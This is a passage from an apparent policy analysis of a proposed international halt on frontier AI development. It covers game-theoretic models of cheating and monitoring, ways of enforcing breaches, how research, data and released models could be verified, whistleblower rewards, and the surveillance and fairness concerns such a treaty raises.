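where F is the leader's frozen capability and F_B is the follower's. The second term represents ideas the follower picks up from the leader, which close about 11% of the gap each month (δ ≈ 0.11). This help fades as the gap narrows, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own research, which a larger stock of chips speeds up. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 if it cheated after two. The leader's lead in capability stays the same throughout, but its time to respond is cut by more than half.

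Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to cooperate. Monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both will pay for it. If m is the rate at which inspectors would discover a breach, the two conditions are

ξ / w ≤ m ≤ G / η

Here w is the time available to respond, ξ measures the temptation to cheat, G is what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing, and η is the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383, G is 1.5 and η is 27. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 discoveries a month, which deters cheating only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is less than 6.9 months.

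| Case | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the planned end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. Beyond that limit, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

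The dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the values of cooperation, cheating and monitoring for illustration. With the much higher risks of catastrophe that Gan uses elsewhere, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that being overtaken at the frozen frontier is a decisive loss, but in the model's simulation, a leader that waits until the end of the pause still reaches the next major level of capability first.

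At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time. That is enough to deter cheating in the example, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would need much better monitoring than deterrence requires.

The model's finding that the response time shrinks is more reliable than any of its dates. This happens because chips accumulate while capability stands still, and the response time is even shorter if the follower has more compute. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and cooperation would never work at the baseline cost. If the countries stopped adding compute during the pause, the response time in the model would stay constant. The draft treaty could help, since it lets the Executive Council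 limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

### Acting on a breach

A limit on compute also needs enforcement, because finding a breach doesn't stop it. In nuclear arms control, the IAEA checks compliance but mostly refers violations to governments and the United Nations Security Council. The draft treaty separates checking from enforcement in a similar way. National authorities would punish companies and researchers who broke the rules, and other countries would have to deal with a government that broke them.

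An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Baker and colleagues suggest starting small when the evidence is unclear, such as with a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips. If the Executive Council agreed there had been a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. But it would again need consensus, so the United States or China could block a decision against itself.

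The draft therefore lets any member act without the council's approval. A country would normally try sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans first. As a last resort, it could sabotage a project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the council would review the action afterwards. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably put heavy pressure on a smaller country. Enforcement between the two would depend on whether one was willing to risk a serious conflict with the other.

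Both outcomes have occurred with nuclear weapons programs. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under the draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, but a government determined to break out could ignore both conditions.

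In Gan's model, the injured country responds by restarting its own AI development. The threat to restart is credible only if regaining its position is worth the extra cost and danger. Carrying out the threat would end the halt.

A government that openly broke the agreement could act faster than any of these procedures. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft's training limit within three hours and complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days. Countries could prepare by using chips that stop working without regular permission from several governments, or by keeping large clusters in third countries. The draft mentions both but requires neither, and Baker and colleagues warn that such controls need approval from several parties to prevent abuse. Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories would give other countries far more time, since a violator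 might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this option because the world would also lose the use of today's models.

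## Whether limits on research, data and released models can be verified

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects governments to need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, because better methods would gradually weaken a limit on chips. These limits are harder to check than limits on chips because researchers can test many ideas with little equipment. Inspectors could probably watch known AI companies fairly closely, but they would depend mostly on informants and spies to find a small secret project.

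### What is already public, and what nobody has built yet

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* gave a common reply, that the genie was already out of the bottle. The full argument is that a halt cannot hold because training methods and code are public, nobody can recall released weights, and researchers can test new ideas on clusters too small to detect.

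The claim about methods is largely true up to about 2024, but the leading companies have published much less about their newer models. Scher thinks that if they also kept their methods and data secure during a halt, a secret project would have to rely on what open developers know, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would delay the project at first but would not stop it from progressing later.

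The claim about weights is true only of models that people can download. If a model runs on its owner's computers, a government can have it withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, three days after their public release. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts. Anthropic objected that other public models offered comparable capability. If so, people could still get that capability after the two models were withdrawn.

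The claim about small experiments is also partly true. Barnett's earlier survey suggests that eight H100s would have been enough to develop many past methods, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers need much larger trials to learn which methods still help in a frontier model, and those trials are easier to detect.

Even if all three claims were fully true, they would not show that new capability can't be prevented, only that nobody can withdraw what already exists. Progress beyond GPT-4 took years of research and larger training runs, which a halt in 2023 might have stopped. A halt today could stop the leaders from advancing, though followers would keep every model they had already downloaded.

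Barnett sorts the developments that would weaken a halt by how easily governments could undo them. Better methods are almost impossible to undo, and so is the training or release of a dangerous model. Untracked chips would be hard to bring back under control, but a country that refuses inspections could still change its mind. The argument from public code therefore gets stronger the longer governments wait.

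### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret government project with good security and perhaps a hidden data centre. Inspectors may not know the project exists. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but is well known and generally obeys the law. The third is academics and others with few resources, who may act out of conviction. They would probably make slow progress unless they found a fundamentally new approach.

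He lists 28 mechanisms that could help, in four groups, and informally ranks those in each group by their benefits and drawbacks. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would give other countries more confidence but are not verification in the usual sense.

| What the mechanisms cover | Number | Scher's first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Someone has to know about the project and report it |
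| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code | Inspectors must know about the organisation |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Covers only monitored chips |
| Spread of models, methods and data | 3 | Preventing models that can automate AI research | Nobody can yet establish the most a model can do |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at uncovering secret projects. Agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. Researchers who break the rules out of conviction may reveal themselves by publishing their results. The IAEA already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

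At a company known to inspectors, an AI system could screen all code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible breaches. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would need proof that the company had submitted everything and that the system was reliable. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues more generally that independent auditors can check limits on frontier development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Under a halt, auditors would also have to look for banned research.

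The review of training runs can expose secret research because a secret project with a better method will want to use it on a large cluster. Inspectors would monitor most large clusters, so they could compare the methods in each declared run with those already known. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. This check is most useful against scale-dependent innovations, which provide little benefit on a few hidden chips. It would not detect a method that works well at small scale and is used only at the hidden site.

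Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods don't explain. Such tests can justify an investigation but can't prove a breach, because nobody can predict accurately how capable a model will be. According to a United Nations science brief (2025), current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove its properties to others, and compute is a more promising thing to check.

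### How many researchers, and how much less research

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The estimate comes from the draft treaty, for which Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named for six leading models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. After allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers. The head of Amazon's AI research laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model.

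Authorities could keep in touch with a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A new approach that needed only a few people and ordinary computers could come from someone outside the smaller group.

If a criminal ban cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as Scher speculatively estimates, a hidden project would take much longer to catch up. Let s be the share of effort that remains. The catch-up formula for a project with 1/R of the frontier's compute becomes

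t = ln(R) / (s^λ × ln(a))

where a is the yearly gain in efficiency before the ban, and λ is at most 1 because of duplicated work, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. The table applies the formula to a project with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, if methods previously improved threefold a year.

| Research effort that remains | Catch-up time if λ = 1 | Catch-up time if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 years | 6 years |
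| 10% | 63 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 630 years | 63 years |

If methods had been improving sixfold a year, the 20 years would fall to 12. One breakthrough could greatly shorten the longest times, so they are not forecasts, but they do show that a halt can gain decades without stopping all research.

The calculation assumes that the hidden project benefits from all the research that continues. Several secret projects that didn't share results would each advance more slowly. The larger problem is that a government running its own project won't imprison the people it employs, so criminal penalties would reduce research mainly at companies and among lone researchers. If one government secretly kept a fifth of the world's former research effort going, Scher's range would be too low.

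### Inspectors, secrecy and rewards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, with two at each commercial plant. This is a good model for monitoring a known AI company, which also has identifiable staff and premises. But banned research can look much like permitted work on the same computers, so AI inspectors would need to understand the research itself. Under the draft treaty, the AI inspectors would come from the United States and China, whereas the nuclear inspectors work for their own government.

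Surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a better model for investigating suspected secret projects. A search could turn up useful evidence, because researchers need records of their ideas and experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. No country has ever requested a surprise inspection under the convention. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may have been reluctant to accuse each other, so the lack of requests is weak evidence of how well such inspections would work.

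American nuclear law is a precedent for controlling ideas. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the doctrine violated free speech.

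A similar rule could slow the spread of new AI methods, but a large body of knowledge is already public. Secrecy also had mixed results in the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited success when he urged colleagues to keep fission research secret. Another concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would not keep key AI ideas from leaking.

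Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning toxin genes. AI researchers disagree more about the danger, and their employers have far more money at stake.

Rewards for whistleblowers have a stronger record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Fines can fund these rewards when the violator is a company, but a secret government project would pay no fines, so whistleblowers on its staff would need a reward from another source and a safe place to go. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

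A ban would also close a gap in existing law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The draft treaty would make such agreements unenforceable against people reporting a breach. New protections can still be weaker than they look. California passed an AI whistleblower law in 2025, but late amendments had narrowed who qualifies, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

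### Whether inspectors can check training data

Better data can save as much compute as better algorithms can, so a halt on research would have to cover data too. Companies could record everything they train on and let inspectors review the records. The inspectors would then need proof that each company had trained on that data and nothing else. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but Scher thinks they need more work.

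Deciding which data to ban is also hard. A new mixture of ordinary web pages can improve a model without containing anything suspicious. Simple rules, such as a limit on AI-generated text or a list of models that may supply it, are easier to check. Such a list would restrict distillation too. Scher also suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research, to prevent the development of models that could automate that research. But a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because further training or better prompts might bring it out.

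All these checks apply to training on declared chips, so they could restrain the leaders and any follower that trains openly, but not someone who copies a data collection to a hidden site.

### What authorities can still restrict after a release

Running a released model takes far fewer chips than training it. The best open models are about a terabyte and fit on 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty lets anyone own outside a monitored site. The draft accepts that people will keep running existing models this way.

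*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to limit the spread of more dangerous models, all of which have to be in place before a model is released. Developers could give access only to selected users, build models that run only on particular hardware, or find training methods that prevent others from adding dangerous skills later. Governments could also restrict the publication of weights.

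After a model is released, authorities can still stop people from training it further on large, monitored clusters. They could also require monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this requirement to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record. Neither measure would stop someone from running the model on a small private cluster.

Some supporters of a halt would go further and withdraw existing models. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* distinguishes such a rollback from a freeze on new models, and suggests that as algorithms improve, a future ban might need to cover models as small as GPT-4. A rollback can end public access to a closed model, but other countries couldn't verify that its owner had deleted it, because training spreads many copies across different chips and developers save more during training. Barnett calls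 verifying deletion an unsolved problem, which is a strong reason to prevent developers from training a dangerous model in the first place.

### What changes when AI does the research

Monitoring a few thousand experts helps only while AI research needs them. Scher points out that a secret project currently needs both skilled people and chips, but would need only chips if AI could do all the work. People still direct most research at the leading companies, so monitoring researchers might help a halt that began today, but less than the draft treaty's designers expected in 2025.

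Copies of an AI system that does research are easier to make and harder to find than human experts, but monitoring them raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. On declared chips, automated filters could check all of a model's inputs and outputs for banned research. AI companies already use such filters to detect people trying to make biological weapons. But to rule out secret research, inspectors would have to cover nearly every cluster that could run a capable model.

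Small hidden sites would still be limited by their chips. A site with 16 H100s could run one copy of a terabyte-sized model and have three chips left for experiments, while a site with 100 could run seven copies and have nine left. One copy can work on many tasks at once, and a smaller model would need fewer chips, but a hidden site would still have far less AI labour than the companies have now. So once AI does most of the research, checking research would mostly mean finding chips.

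### Freedom, surveillance and unequal rules

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new government department has set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Staff at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but its chances looked poor when Cappelletti (2026) reported on it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

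The bill's vague wording is a serious problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models have. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Someone who had downloaded a capable open model might therefore risk being penalized.

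The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by keeping existing models legal and letting researchers ask officials whether a project is allowed. But officials could revise what is allowed as methods change, which makes it hard for researchers to predict what work might send them to prison. Three other bills in Congress would have a regulator test advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. That approach interferes less with research, but it wouldn't stop the methods behind those models from improving.

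A research ban would also restrict speech and teaching, because the draft forbids countries to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that the eventual alternative, extending inspections to home computers, would be more intrusive. This is a good argument for including research in a long halt, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the halt is unjustified. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, objects that a ban would give up medical breakthroughs and cheaper goods. The draft exempts research on specific uses such as drug discovery, but the benefits of better general-purpose models would still be lost.

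Checking the ban would require surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers might have to give interviews, accept monitoring software on their work devices and report job changes. Another version of the draft's *Article IX* would also let authorities track their whereabouts. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Possible safeguards include automated reviews that reveal only breaches and interviews overseen by the researcher's home country, though home-country oversight offers little protection from a repressive home government.

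Scher and colleagues argue that continuing the race would be worse for freedom, because superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is without a halt, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect.

The rules would also apply unequally. The United States and China would interview researchers and supply auditors, and could veto surprise inspections of themselves, while most other countries would have no veto. Hatz describes similar criticism of nuclear controls run by a small group of advanced states. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Scher and colleagues hope to attract other countries by letting members keep and buy AI chips under supervision.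 A study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On this view, there will be no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.
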